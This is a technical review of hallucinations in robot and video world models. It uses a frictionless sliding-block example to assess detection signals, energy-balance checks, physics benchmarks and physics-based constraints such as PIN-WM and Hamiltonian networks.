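They propose one signal for each of their three types of hallucination: errors in the encoder and decoder (perceptual), predictions that ignore the action (action-marginalised), and rollouts that drift into implausible events (scene-diverging). The round-trip residual decodes the predicted latent state ẑ into an image, encodes the image again, and measures how far the result is from ẑ:

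u_r = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖

Flow instability measures how much the model keeps changing its answer as it removes the noise. With x̂(i) for its estimate of the final answer at step i,

u_f = average of ‖x̂(i+1) − x̂(i)‖ over the second half of the steps

The third signal repeats the prediction N times from different random noise, with the same history and action:

u_s = variance of ẑ across the N repeats

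They call this the variance between seeds. The seeds are starting points for the noise in one trained model, not separately trained models. Finally, they divide each of the three signals by the latent state's typical change per step, because fast scenes raise them all.

A model of a sliding block that leaves out friction would pass all three tests. Given a speed of 1, it predicts a speed of 1, an ordinary value that would survive decoding and re-encoding. A denoising version could settle on 1 as quickly as a correct model settles on 0.98, and its repeated predictions would scatter just as narrowly around 1.

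The signals did track errors on MMBench2. Across 9,000 held-out clips, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.8 with how much a rollout improved on repeating the last frame. The next table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a signal is higher for a case with the fault than for one without it (0.5 is no better than guessing).

| Signal | Model ignores the action | Rollout diverges |
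|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Variance between seeds | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Amount of motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of frames for the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

The right-hand column is weaker evidence for the signals than it appears, because the amount of motion alone does almost as well. Hansen and Wang count a rollout as divergent if it is no more accurate than repeating the last frame, which is hard to beat when little is moving. The signals are also higher in those scenes because they are divided by the amount of motion. This probably explains part of the −0.8 correlation too. The evidence is stronger for ignored actions, where all three signals clearly do better than the amount of motion.

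### Is hallucination a coverage problem?

Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is "inherently a data coverage issue". They show that in several tasks the round-trip residual is highest in places the recordings rarely cover. They also continued training while sampling every task equally often, because the 20 tasks with the most video have 26% of all frames and the 20 with the least have 0.7%. Rollouts became more accurate, predictions depended more on the actions, and all three signals fell.

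Their other evidence comes from the 10 tasks the model had never seen. They used several methods to collect 50 trajectories per task from the simulator, continued training the model on each set, and then used it to plan. In the curiosity method, the planner searches for actions with a high predicted round-trip residual and carries them out.

| New data for the unseen tasks | Planning score (0 to 1) |
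|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| Doing nothing | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |
| All sources together | 0.390 |

Curiosity reached 90% of the expert score without needing an expert, but its improvement over the score with no new data was 57% as large as the expert's. Each score averages only three episodes per task, so the smaller differences could be chance.

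The row for doing nothing is unusual because those recordings made the model's rollouts far more accurate as images, but the planning score fell. One possible reason is that the planner starts its search from a policy that imitates the recordings, and a policy that has learned to sit still is a poor starting point. Another possible reason is that a model can't learn what actions do from recordings in which nobody acts.

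The coverage hypothesis explains some wrong laws well. Recordings of the controller that cancels the block's friction can include every speed, but never a speed of 1 with no push. Hansen and Wang mean coverage of states and actions together, so this case fits their hypothesis, but only recordings with different pushes would fill the gap. In Wang and colleagues' gravity experiments, more data of the same kind increased the error. They trained an energy-conserving model only on attraction and tested it on repulsion, and its error rose from 0.76 with 32 training trajectories to 2.67 with 512.

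A model can learn other wrong laws even when its data cover the relevant situations well. Treating noisy speed readings as true speeds makes the model overestimate the block's friction by 50%, however many recordings there are. Deleting failed grasps makes a weak grip look reliable, even if weak grips are common in the data. In both cases the model is wrong about familiar situations, so a signal that responds to unfamiliarity won't detect the error.

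Self-evolution makes this worse. After a few rounds of keeping the rollouts where the block slides furthest, nearly frictionless slides would be typical of the model's training data, so the warning signals would probably be at their lowest.

Training several models separately and comparing them is a stronger check than using several seeds. If their starting parameters differ enough, models trained on the controller's recordings learn different combinations of friction and push effect. When the pushes stop, one predicts a speed of 0.61 after a second and another predicts 1.00, which reveals the problem. But if the parameters of all the models start near zero, or weight decay pulls them there, they all learn zero friction and the comparison shows no disagreement. The comparison would also miss a friction error caused by sensor noise, because all the models would learn the same wrong value.

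### Comparing predictions with real transitions

MEND, the method of Alrasheed and colleagues, brings in outside evidence by training a second network on real transitions only. Their training procedure takes a real next state, adds random noise of size σ, and teaches the network to point back towards the real one. The network's output s, known as the score, is an arrow. For a prediction ẑ made from state z, a long arrow means that ẑ is far from anything that really follows z. The same arrow has three uses:

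- Detection uses its squared length, ‖s(ẑ | z)‖².
- Localisation uses its length in each of the 196 patches that make up the latent state.
- Correction moves the prediction along it, to ẑ + σ²·s(ẑ | z).

They tested MEND on an existing world model in two simulated mazes, Wall and PointMaze, using about 500 trajectories to train the network.

| | Wall | PointMaze |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, MEND (AUROC) | 0.801 | 0.691 |
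| Detection, fitting one bell curve to real states (AUROC) | 0.648 | 0.631 |
| Localisation (0.5 is random) | 0.712 | 0.874 |
| Error removed by correcting one step | 6.4% | 3.0% |

Correction improved almost every prediction, but only slightly, and the benefit shrank during rollouts. In Wall, correcting at every step removed 8.2% of the error at the first step and 3.5% at the ninth. The detection figures don't quite measure hallucination as the paper defines it. Alrasheed and colleagues labelled a prediction as hallucinated if its error was above the median, so half of all predictions counted as hallucinated however small their errors were.

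MEND would not detect the block's lost friction, because its network doesn't receive the action as input and the predicted speed would be correct for a block that someone had pushed. Correction wouldn't help either, because Alrasheed and colleagues point out that if an error leads to another valid state, no corrector can distinguish it from the true state.

Another check compared the action the model received with an action inferred from the two states. In Wall, this did no better than guessing (0.490). The paper's explanation is that the world model also receives the action, so even its bad predictions tend to be consistent with that action.

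The idea works for the block, because staying at a speed of 1 implies a push of 0.02, but the model received a push of zero. Chen and Zhu recommend a weaker version, which checks only whether some action within the robot's limits could explain the predicted motion. The frictionless model passes this version, since a push of 0.02 is well within the limits. The stronger version needs recordings with varied pushes. If the only recordings came from the controller that cancels friction, the inferred push at a speed of 1 would be 0.02 whatever happened next, and the check would also flag a correct prediction of 0.98.

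### Changing the action and watching the response

An intervention test runs a model twice from the same state with different actions and compares the results. Chu and colleagues describe a version in which the two action sequences differ at a single step. They note that this kind of test gets much less attention in benchmarks than output quality does.

The easiest measure to compute is whether the prediction changes at all when the actions change. Hansen and Wang shuffle the actions among recordings and divide the model's error with shuffled actions by its error with the correct ones. They count the model as ignoring actions if the ratio is below 1.1. Suppose we apply this test to the controlled block, with blocks sliding in both directions equally often. A model in which neither friction nor pushes have any effect scores 1.00 and fails, as it should. The correct model also fails, with a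 score of 1.08, because the pushes are small compared with the sensor noise. A model with twice the true friction and twice the true push effect scores 1.32 and passes.

The size of a model's response to an action has to be compared with the size of the correct response. *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) makes a similar point about direction, warning that a nonzero response to actions doesn't establish physical understanding. In its two-dimensional test environment, the physics weakened the effects of actions, the observations hid much of what remained, and the model weakened the effects further. *AnyGoal* (2026) reports that models trained on expert behaviour respond less to changed actions in some regions that experts favour. This suggests that they partly predict what an expert would do next instead of what the given action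 causes.

*Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* (2026) compares the response with the truth. If Δ is the real change in outcome and Δ̂ is the predicted change, then

AP = ‖Δ̂ − Δ‖/‖Δ‖

Suppose the block's model gets the effect of a push right but leaves out friction, and the changed action is an extra push of 0.1 at the start. One step later, the extra speed is 0.1 in both the model and reality, so AP is zero despite the missing friction. After one second, friction has reduced the real difference to 0.037, but the model still predicts 0.1. AP is then 1.7, which is worse than the 1.0 of a model that ignores pushes.

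Measuring Δ is hard on a real robot, so it is simpler to replay a real execution in the model, as WorldOracle does. Which recordings are replayed matters more than how many. If friction and pushes both have no effect in the model, replaying the controller's own recordings would not reveal the error, but replaying a single recording in which the pushes stop for a second would.

In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran intervention tests on six video generators. They trained the generators on 5,206 simulated clips of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The generators had to predict the lamp's motion from the ceiling's, and the training loss contained no physics terms. In new cases, the researchers halved, replaced or stopped the shaking after six seconds. They counted a generator as following the change if its error was less than half the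 size of the true change in motion. The most accurate generator, Wan, followed the change in 60 of 63 tests, and the least accurate did in 27.

The generators had also learned roughly the right friction. Once the shaking stopped, the real swing shrank by 3% every two seconds, and the generated swings shrank by 2–6%. The results were worse when the generators started from one still image of a raised lamp. Wan was still close, with a damping ratio (a measure of how quickly a swing dies away) of 0.0053 against a true value of 0.005. But in three of the others the swing mostly grew, which can't happen to an object that nothing is pushing. The same three had done well after seeing two seconds of motion, so they had probably learned the law but started from a wrong estimate of the lamp's initial state.

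The measured friction also depended on how the researchers ran the rollout. The generators produce video in two-second pieces, and keeping only part of each piece before generating the next could roughly double Wan's damping. An engineer who measures a model's friction therefore has to use the planner's rollout settings.

### Checking the energy

Chen and Zhu suggest measuring how far rollouts violate known invariants, such as conservation of energy. For the sliding block, this test passes the incorrect frictionless model and fails a correct one. The block's kinetic energy per unit of mass, ½v², stays at 0.5 forever in the frictionless model but falls to 13% of its starting value within a second in a correct model. The test suited Bao's pendulum because it had no friction.

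Total energy is conserved, but friction turns the block's motion into heat, which the model doesn't track. Wang and colleagues tested models built to conserve energy on a simulated system with strong drag. The system's true energy fell at a rate of 0.091, but the energy the models predicted barely fell.

A less demanding test checks whether a passive object ever gains energy. This catches some serious errors. In *Motion Without State* (2026), a video model generated balls rolling down one ramp and up another, and in 63 of the 72 measurable climbs, the ball rose above its starting height. But the test would miss a block that wrongly slides without friction, because the block never gains energy.

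The right test for the block accounts for where the energy goes. The change in kinetic energy equals the work done by the push minus the loss to friction:

½v(t+1)² − ½v(t)² = (u − k·v(t)) · (v(t) + v(t+1))/2

From a starting speed of 1 with no push, the frictionless model predicts no change in energy, while a friction k of 0.02 requires a loss of about 0.02. If nobody knows k, an engineer can solve the equation for it using real recordings and then using the model's rollouts. The recordings give 0.02 and the rollouts give 0.

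The energy balance works even when a controller offsets the friction, provided the engineer knows how much energy the pushes supply. At a speed of 1, the controller adds 0.02 units of energy per step and the block's energy stays the same, so friction must remove 0.02 units per step. A model in which neither friction nor the pushes have any effect cannot account for the energy the controller adds.

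Wang and colleagues used a balance of this kind to measure drag from simulated video of moving disks:

ΔE ≈ −2γKΔt

Here E is the total energy, K is the kinetic energy, Δt is the elapsed time, and γ is the drag rate (1 per second for the sliding block). For disks with a true rate of 1.5, the estimate was 1.63. For disks with no drag it was −0.006, and for the first video played backwards it was −1.66. A model that learned the drag rate during training estimated 0.84 for the disks with no drag. An earlier version of the method used kinetic energy alone, which failed because bodies that attract each other speed up as they fall together. Including the potential energy fixed this, but it requires knowing the force between the bodies, which would have to be worked out first for real video.

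Sensor noise affects this friction estimate less than it affects a least-squares fit. Over many steps at typical speeds with no push, noise adds an average of 0.005 to the block's measured energy both before and after each step, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Dividing the average energy loss by the average energy gives a friction estimate only 1% too low.

An energy balance may still not distinguish between similar friction laws. *Modeling the Frictional Driving of a Gyroscope Casing by a Spinning Rotor* (2026) checked several fitted friction models against measurements of a real gyroscope. Energy balanced to within about 2% in all of them, and one of the models that balanced best in one case was the worst in another.

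An engineer could also use such a balance to track a world model through self-evolution with little computation. In the loop that keeps the furthest-sliding rollouts, the measured friction would fall from round to round, revealing drift that the training loss does not show. The engineer would still have to measure friction on the real table to know which value was right.

### Physics benchmarks for video models

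In their January survey, Chen and Zhu wrote that no physics score was as widely accepted as the standard scores for visual realism. That still appears to be true, but benchmarks have moved towards measuring motion instead of asking a judge whether a video looks right. *PVBench* (2026) has 600 prompts, 30% of them involving robots or other physical agents, and uses specialised vision models to measure how objects move and check whether conservation laws hold. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) tests eight video models on 40 mechanics, optics, fluids and heat tasks with measurable criteria. It criticises an older benchmark, Physics-IQ, for scoring similarity to reference videos instead of testing physical laws directly.

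In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring friction itself. They gave ten video models an opening image and a prompt stating the gravity, friction and starting speed. They then replayed each scene in a physics simulator with different values until the simulated motion matched the generated video. A sliding object slows down at a rate of μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravity, so they could estimate only the product from the video. To estimate friction, they had to hold gravity at its stated value.

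The lowest errors of any model were 74% for gravity, 69% for friction and 54% for speed. The same procedure gave errors of 1–4% when applied to correct simulated videos. When asked for the Moon's gravity of 1.62 m/s², the model with the lowest gravity error produced motion that fitted 11.8 m/s², which is stronger than the Earth's gravity.

Models often produced the correct outcome while breaking the laws of physics. Of 2,385 gravity results, 929 had the correct outcome, such as a can touching a box, but a large error in gravity. The evaluation therefore also used 51 pairs of scenes in which changing one condition flips the outcome. The best model got both outcomes right in 42% of the cases that the automatic judge could decide. Image similarity was no guide to physical correctness, since a frozen video of the opening image beat every model on a standard measure of pixel accuracy.

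The models may still have usable physics despite these results. The numbers came in a text prompt, and a model that can't turn a gravity of "1.62" into slow falling may still predict how things fall on Earth. A robot's world model usually has to infer friction from recent motion, as the lamp generators did with some success.

Benchmark scores reveal even less about control. A model could score perfectly on scenes where objects move by themselves, yet make predictions that don't respond to a robot's commands. The frictionless block model would fail any benchmark that measured friction, but a planner can still use it to control the speed well by measuring and replanning at every step. *PhysResponse* does not establish whether better scores would lead to better robot policies. Testing this would require measuring the same models' friction errors and their success on real tasks, over the planning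 horizon the robot uses.

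## Physical constraints and real data as corrections

To counter causal hallucination, Chen and Zhu propose physical anchoring, which uses the laws of physics to shape what a model learns and keep it from drifting away from those laws as it self-evolves. Their examples range from writing the equations of motion into the model to having it learn physical regularities from video. The experiments behind these examples test models trained on recordings, and none retrains a model on its own rollouts over several rounds. They therefore show how anchoring affects a model's predictions, but not whether it would stop drift.

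An anchor can fix the form of a physical law, but a value such as the friction coefficient still has to be measured. Chen and Zhu call the laws of physics "immutable", which is true of Newton's laws for a robot's purposes, but a friction coefficient differs from table to table and changes when somebody spills water.

### Writing the equations into the model

In *PIN-WM*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a world model for robots that push or poke objects without grasping them. Its transition function is a physics engine for rigid bodies. In the engine, solid objects can't overlap, and the friction force can't exceed the friction coefficient times the contact force. The unknowns are the object's mass, inertia, bounciness and friction. The engine is differentiable, so a computer can calculate how a small change in any of these properties would change the predicted motion.

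The robot finds the unknowns in four steps:

1. It moves a camera around the object and fits thousands of small coloured disks that reproduce the object's appearance from any angle.
2. It pushes the object along a straight line and films what happens.
3. The model simulates the same push with its current guesses, and draws the frames that the camera should have seen.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the guesses to reduce the squared difference between the drawn frames and the film.

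A policy then trains in many copies of the model, whose parameters vary by up to 10% around the fitted values. Li and colleagues call these copies "digital cousins". They tested the policies on pushing an object to a target position and on flipping one over:

| Method | Push, simulated | Flip, simulated | Push, real | Flip, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIN-WM with digital cousins | 97% | 83% | 75% | 65% |
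| PIN-WM without them | 92% | 70% | 65% | 60% |
| ASID (fits the physics without gradients) | 58% | 11% | 40% | 10% |
| Physics parameters varied over a wide range | 33% | 32% | 10% | 25% |
| Dreamer V2 (no built-in physics) | 1% | 0% | not tested | not tested |

The simulated results favor PIN-WM because the world it had to learn was another rigid-body simulation, which its equations already described. Dreamer V2 had to learn everything from 100 recorded trajectories, which is very little for a model of that kind. The real trials are better evidence, although each success count comes from only 20 trials. PIN-WM succeeded at 13 flips and ASID at 2, a difference that can't plausibly be luck. PIN-WM's lead in pushing, 15 successes to 8, is less certain.

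PIN-WM also recovered friction well in simulation, estimating 0.0305 against a true value of 0.03 in the pushing task and 0.211 against 0.2 in the flipping task. But Li and colleagues estimated one parameter at a time and held the others at their true values, because identification is "inherently ill-posed" and several sets of parameters can fit the same film. The friction estimates could be worse if every parameter were unknown. Even with the other parameters known, the mass in the pushing task came out as 0.76 kg instead of 1 kg. This error may do little harm, since a sliding object slows down at the same rate whatever its mass, which is also why its mass is hard to estimate from film. A policy trained with the true parameters succeeded in 98% of simulated pushes, only one percentage point more than PIN-WM's policy, so the fitted combination was at least good enough for that task.

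The sliding block's controller caused the same kind of ambiguity, between friction and the effect of a push. A built-in physics equation resolves this ambiguity only if it also specifies the effect of a push.

PIN-WM needs to know the object's shape in advance, and it can't represent cloth or anything else that bends. Its friction law can also be wrong, because it assumes that friction doesn't depend on speed. That suits a dry table, but the sliding block behaves as if it were on oil. Suppose an engineer fits a constant loss of speed per step to one second of the block's slide, starting from a speed of 1. The best fit is about 0.0142 per step, which predicts a speed of 0.29 at the end of that second, when the true speed is 0.36. That error might be acceptable, but the model then has the block stop after 1.4 seconds, when the real block still has 24% of its starting speed.

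A model can drift even when it has exactly the right equation. In the loop that kept the rollouts where the block slid furthest, the model had that equation, and its friction still fell to zero. Chen and Zhu write that explicit physics confines the search to "physically interpretable quantities", and zero friction is one such quantity. An engineer could limit the damage by forbidding any k outside 0.015 to 0.025, but somebody would first have to measure the table to choose those limits.

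### Depth, moving points and physics labels

*RoboScape* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added two tasks to the training of a robot video model. With each frame, the model has to predict a depth map, which gives the distance from the camera to every visible point. It also has to keep its internal representations of selected moving points similar from frame to frame, so that a corner of a box is still represented as that corner when the box moves. Other neural networks supply the target depth maps and track the points, so these targets are estimates.

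This is mostly geometry, although Chen and Zhu present it as physical structure that the model infers from the agreement between different views of a scene. A block that slides without friction can have a consistent shape at every moment, and its corners look the same at any speed. The depth maps come from the same recordings as the images, so if a controller hid the friction in the video, it would be hidden in the depth maps too.

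Shang and colleagues removed the tasks one at a time to see what each contributed:

| Extra tasks in training | Depth error (lower is better) | Sensitivity to actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3565 | 1.99 |
| Depth only | 0.3417 | 2.95 |
| Moving points only | 0.3921 | 3.49 |
| Both | 0.3600 | 3.34 |

The complete model scores slightly worse on depth than the one with neither task. The depth task helps by itself, but the moving-points task cancels the gain. The improvement in sensitivity to actions looks much larger, though it may partly be a mistake. The 1.99 in the first row matches the figure for Genie, another model in the paper, to four decimal places (1.9871), although the two models' other scores all differ. The measure also shows only how strongly the video responds to an action, not whether the response is correct.

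RoboScape can still be useful without a law of friction. On a simulated lifting task, the success rates of different policies in RoboScape correlated at 0.953 with their success rates in the simulator. An engineer could reasonably use it to pick the better of two policies for that task.

*WISA* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gave a video generator physical information in words and numbers. For each of 32,000 training videos, a language model described the physics, chose from 29 categories such as "collision" or "melting", and estimated the density, duration and temperature involved. About 75% of the category labels were right. In one description, the amplitude of a swing gradually decreases. This is an effect of friction, but the description doesn't include a rate, so it would fit a swing that stops in a minute as well as one that stops in an hour.

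On 344 prompts, the share of videos that an automatic judge rated as physically consistent rose from 0.33 to 0.38, or about 17 more videos. On another 160 prompts, it rose from 0.41 to 0.43, about three more. Both gains are small and may be partly due to chance. The judge was also unreliable, giving 0.08 out of 1 to a video in which an object correctly hit the water before the splash. Using ordinary videos with the same kind of labels did not improve physical consistency, so the choice of clear physical examples seems to matter. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method imposes no constraints such as energy conservation or Newton's laws. The method also does not take robot actions as input, which makes it the weakest of these anchors for control.

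### Physics that a video model picks up by itself

V-JEPA, a family of video models from Meta, has no physical constraint. During training, the model receives a video with parts masked out and predicts the latent representation of the missing parts. Chen and Zhu write that it penalises "physically nonsensical transitions", but the loss penalises every wrong prediction the same way, whether or not it breaks a physical law, so any physics the model learns is a by-product of learning to predict.

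In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested for such a by-product with a method from infant psychology. They tested the model on pairs of videos that differed in one respect, such as whether a ball reappeared after rolling behind a screen. The model's "surprise" is the distance between its predicted representation of the next frames and the representation of the actual frames. A pair counts as correct if the impossible video produces more surprise.

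V-JEPA got 98% of pairs right on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, where guessing would get 50%. A model that predicted pixels and two large multimodal language models did little better than untrained networks. This is good evidence that predicting representations can teach a model that objects persist and move continuously. But when the researchers tested a smaller V-JEPA on each property separately, training made no significant difference on solidity or collisions in GRASP, or on gravity or solidity in InfLevel. A robot needs to understand these properties when it touches things. The researchers also chose the length of video context that gave the best score for each property, so the results are closer to a best case than to what a user would get.

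Later tests were harder. *IntPhys 2* (2025) uses photorealistic scenes with shadows and moving cameras. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) tested three V-JEPA models on it in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*. The models scored between 50% and 54%, while people score 96%. The model trained on over a million hours of video got 52%, and one trained on 128 hours got 54%, so training on more video of the usual kind evidently doesn't solve the problem.

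Surprise, measured as prediction error, can also be a misleading measure of whether an event is physically possible. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tested V-JEPA 2 on rendered scenes of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. The ball then either stopped at platform height or kept falling. The model's average error was higher when the ball stopped, whether over the platform or the gap. This is correct over the gap, where nothing is there to stop the ball, but over the platform it means that the error was lower when the ball passed through a solid object than when it landed. A single threshold for flagging impossible events was right 53.9% of the time and flagged every lawful landing on the platform.

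A model can also score correctly for the wrong reason. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) compared surprise over the whole image with surprise at the location of the violation. For one V-JEPA model, the two measures gave different answers on 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of those, the model was right only because of higher errors elsewhere in the image. That model was early in training, and by the end of training the two measures agreed on about 89% of pairs. But on a test of whether objects keep moving in the same direction, all four models scored below 50% by either measure.

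Despite these results, the models may still contain some physics. Hristov and colleagues trained a simple classifier on V-JEPA 2's representations that separated possible from impossible events 58% of the time on IntPhys 2. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) reports that the middle layers of V-JEPA 2's encoder gave better results on the surprise test than its final layers. Measurements from outside the video may also help a little. *Time-JEPA* (2026) added recorded physical time series to a video model's training and raised its GRASP score by 2.2 points, to 57.8%.

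Even a much better version might not keep a changing model accurate, because surprise is measured against the model's own predictions. Once the sliding block's model has lost friction, it predicts that an unpushed block will stay at a speed of 1, so the real slowdown to 0.98 counts as surprising and endless gliding does not. An engineer could measure surprise against a frozen older version of the model instead, but that version would pass on its own systematic errors.

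### When the anchor removes the friction

A Hamiltonian network goes further than any of these, because it conserves a learned energy exactly. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, had a network learn a single quantity H, which depends on position q and momentum p. The motion then follows from H by the equations of Hamiltonian mechanics:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

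H can't change along any predicted path, whatever the network has learned, because the two terms in its rate of change cancel:

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)·(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)·(∂H/∂q) = 0

Hamiltonian networks work very well when nothing dissipates energy. Greydanus and colleagues trained one, along with an ordinary network, on images of a simulated frictionless pendulum. In the ordinary network's rollouts, the swing quickly died away, as it would with friction. The Hamiltonian network stayed close to the true motion for hundreds of frames.

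On the sliding block it makes the opposite error. If the block's mass is 1, its momentum p equals its speed. Position must change at rate p, so H = ½p² + V(q) for some function V. The force on the block is then −dV/dq, which depends only on where the block is. Friction depends on how fast the block is moving, so no choice of V can produce it. If the recordings show blocks sliding both ways equally often all over the table, the best available fit is a flat V, which gives no force, so the constraint forces k = 0 and the speed stays constant.

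If the recordings are so narrow that every block starts from the same place at the same speed, the network can match the slowdown exactly by adding a nonexistent hill for the block to climb. The model then conserves its energy perfectly, but it predicts that a block sent back the other way would speed up by itself.

Greydanus and colleagues saw the problem in measurements of a real pendulum, which had a little friction. The true energy fell slightly, while the network's stayed roughly constant. They call this "a fundamental limitation" and say that friction needs a separate model. The problem may be hard to see in the training loss, since leaving out the block's friction raises the one-step loss by only 4%.

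Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, then asked whether energy conservation was why these networks did well. They compared Hamiltonian networks with neural ODEs, ordinary networks that learn rates of change, on rollouts 20 times longer than those in training. For a given prediction error, Hamiltonian networks violated conservation of the system's true energy as much as neural ODEs did. A Hamiltonian network exactly conserves the energy it learned, which can differ from the true energy. Penalising an ordinary network for departing from Hamiltonian structure didn't help.

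The improvement came from second-order structure, the much weaker assumption that position changes only through velocity and that forces change only velocity. Adding this to an ordinary network closed most of the gap. The rest of the gap appeared in systems described by angles, where H happens to be a simpler function to learn than the forces. Second-order structure holds with or without friction, so the block's model can correctly assume it from the start and learn k from the data.

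Other researchers have kept the Hamiltonian form and added a term for energy that enters or leaves. In SymODEN, which Gruver and colleagues used for comparison, the second equation becomes

dp/dt = −∂H/∂q + g(q, p)·u

where u is a control input, which an engineer can hold constant to represent friction or drag. The network learns g, so it can now represent the block's friction. It can also learn a g of zero, or one that pushes the block along. A stricter version would replace the new term with −D·p and require D to be at least zero. For the block, this gives dH/dt = −D·p², so its energy can fall but never rise. That rules out a block that speeds up by itself, and still permits one that never slows down. On simulated damped systems, Gruver and colleagues found that plain Hamiltonian networks fitted badly, while an ordinary network with second-order structure matched SymODEN with far fewer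 parameters.

The same caution applies to corrections after training, such as the one that Bao applied to a frictionless pendulum.

### Measurements, test actions and simulators

A fresh recording can reveal a wrong coefficient, which an equation alone cannot do. If the equation is right, little data is needed. Suppose the block slides for a second without a push, from a speed of about 1, and a sensor takes 51 noisy readings. Fitting the whole slide at once, with only k and the starting speed unknown, gives a typical error in k of about 0.0016, or 8%. Fitting 50 separate one-step predictions gave a typical error of 0.014. Selecting the furthest-sliding rollouts lowered the friction by 0.004 in a round, so one measured slide per round would probably expose the drift, and a handful almost certainly would.

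A general neural network would learn less from the same slide. The recording would correct its predictions for similar blocks, but the correction would not necessarily carry over to faster blocks or to blocks that somebody is pushing. The best argument for built-in structure is that it applies the information from a few measurements to many situations.

The measurements also have to come from informative actions. Yu and Inamura want robots to use their interactions as experiments, forming hypotheses about what causes what, acting to test them, and revising their models. They distinguish this from ordinary continual learning, which adjusts parameters but keeps the causal structure fixed. The distinction matters if a model has no friction term, because adjusting its existing parameters won't add one. Their argument is conceptual, and they leave open how a robot would reliably discover that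 a term is missing.

*Two Actions from One State* (2026) offers some experimental support for training on varied actions. It trained a world model called Fork-JEPA on pairs of recordings in which different actions follow the same state. The researchers then either moved an object instantly to another place, which no action could do, or changed a colour. In a simple navigation task, Fork-JEPA's error was 7.5 times as high for the impossible move as for the colour change, compared with 1.3 times for LeWM. The advantage was smaller in the two tasks with objects to move (3.4 against 2.5, and 3.0 against 1.9). However, an instant jump is a crude violation of physics, and a model that detects every such jump could still get friction wrong.

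Random actions are the easiest test actions to generate, but they aren't always useful. A robot arm that moves at random will seldom touch a cup, let alone slide one. In Hansen and Wang's experiments, adding recordings of random actions lowered the planning score on new tasks.

Another approach repairs the rollouts before the model trains on them. In 2024, Nate Gillman and colleagues proved that when a generator repeatedly trains on its own output, moving each sample closer to the true distribution can make the loop much more stable. For human movements, they had a simulated body imitate each generated movement in a physics simulator, then trained the generator on the imitations. This prevented collapse even when there was as much synthetic data as real data. Later work has mostly used judges and simulators to select or produce samples, as Yi and colleagues' digit experiments and PhysLoop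 do.

A repaired rollout is only as accurate as the simulator. Suppose a simulator uses a friction of 0.015 for the block's table and fully corrects every rollout. The model's friction becomes 0.015 in the first round and stays there in every later round. If the simulator corrects only halfway and the judge still prefers long slides, the friction settles at 0.011. A simulator whose floors all have ordinary friction would also wrongly correct a realistic video of someone slipping on ice. Fitting the simulator to real pushes first, as PIN-WM does, would avoid these errors, but the correction would again come from real measurements.

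### Structure, coverage or fresh data?

Chen and Zhu put structure first. Hansen and Wang treat hallucination as a problem of coverage, and systems such as *Rollback* keep feeding real recordings to the model as the policy changes. Each remedy deals with some causes of the sliding block's wrong friction and misses others:

| Cause of the wrong friction | Correct equation | More varied recordings | Continual fresh recordings |
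|---|---|---|---|
| A controller hides the friction | Works if the effect of a push is known | Works | Fails if the same controller makes them |
| A penalty favours simple models | Works if the penalty spares the friction term | Helps if more objects slide | Little help |
| The model treats noisy readings as true speeds | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| A judge keeps the furthest-sliding rollouts | Fails | Fails unless they stay in the training data | Helps, in proportion to their share |
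| The table changes after training | Fails | Works if they include such tables and the model can tell which one it is on | Works |

The third row needs a different fitting method, such as comparing a whole slide with a whole rollout. PIN-WM does something similar when it compares its rendered frames with the video.

For a model that keeps retraining on its own rollouts, a continual supply of real data is probably the most important correction. Rollouts can't show how much friction the table has, and a model with the correct equation can still have the wrong friction coefficient. The real recordings must also be informative, so recordings made under a controller that hides the effects of friction won't help. Physical structure in the model is the next most important correction, mainly because it reduces the number of measurements the robot needs.

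Some of this evidence is more direct than the rest. The best evidence for structure is PIN-WM's success on real robots, but that result involved small datasets and no retraining on rollouts. The evidence for coverage comes mostly from simulated tasks. *Rollback*'s comparison of updated and frozen models comes closest to the situation that worries Chen and Zhu, although its model did not train on its own rollouts. Apparently no study has compared the three remedies on the same system over several rounds while tracking a physical quantity.

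The ranking also depends on how well people know the laws. For a rigid box on a dry floor, writing down the equations is an obvious choice. Writing them down for a towel is much harder, and softer constraints such as RoboScape's have the advantage of not needing them. For other drivers on a road, nobody has a law to write down, and a wrong one could be worse than none, as the Hamiltonian network's false hill suggests.

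Medicine is an extreme case. The survivable ranges that Chen and Zhu propose as constraints would catch absurd predictions, but they would miss some dangerous errors. If a drug lowers a patient's blood pressure from 150 to 130 and the model predicts 145, the constraint wouldn't detect the error, because all three numbers are survivable, yet the prediction could lead a doctor to double the dose. Chen and Zhu also describe trial and error in medicine as ethically and practically impossible. That is too strong, because doctors run randomised trials, which assign a treatment independently of the circumstances that normally go with it. Such trials are the closest medical equivalent to switching off the controller for a second, although they are slow and expensive and usually measure average effects in selected patients.
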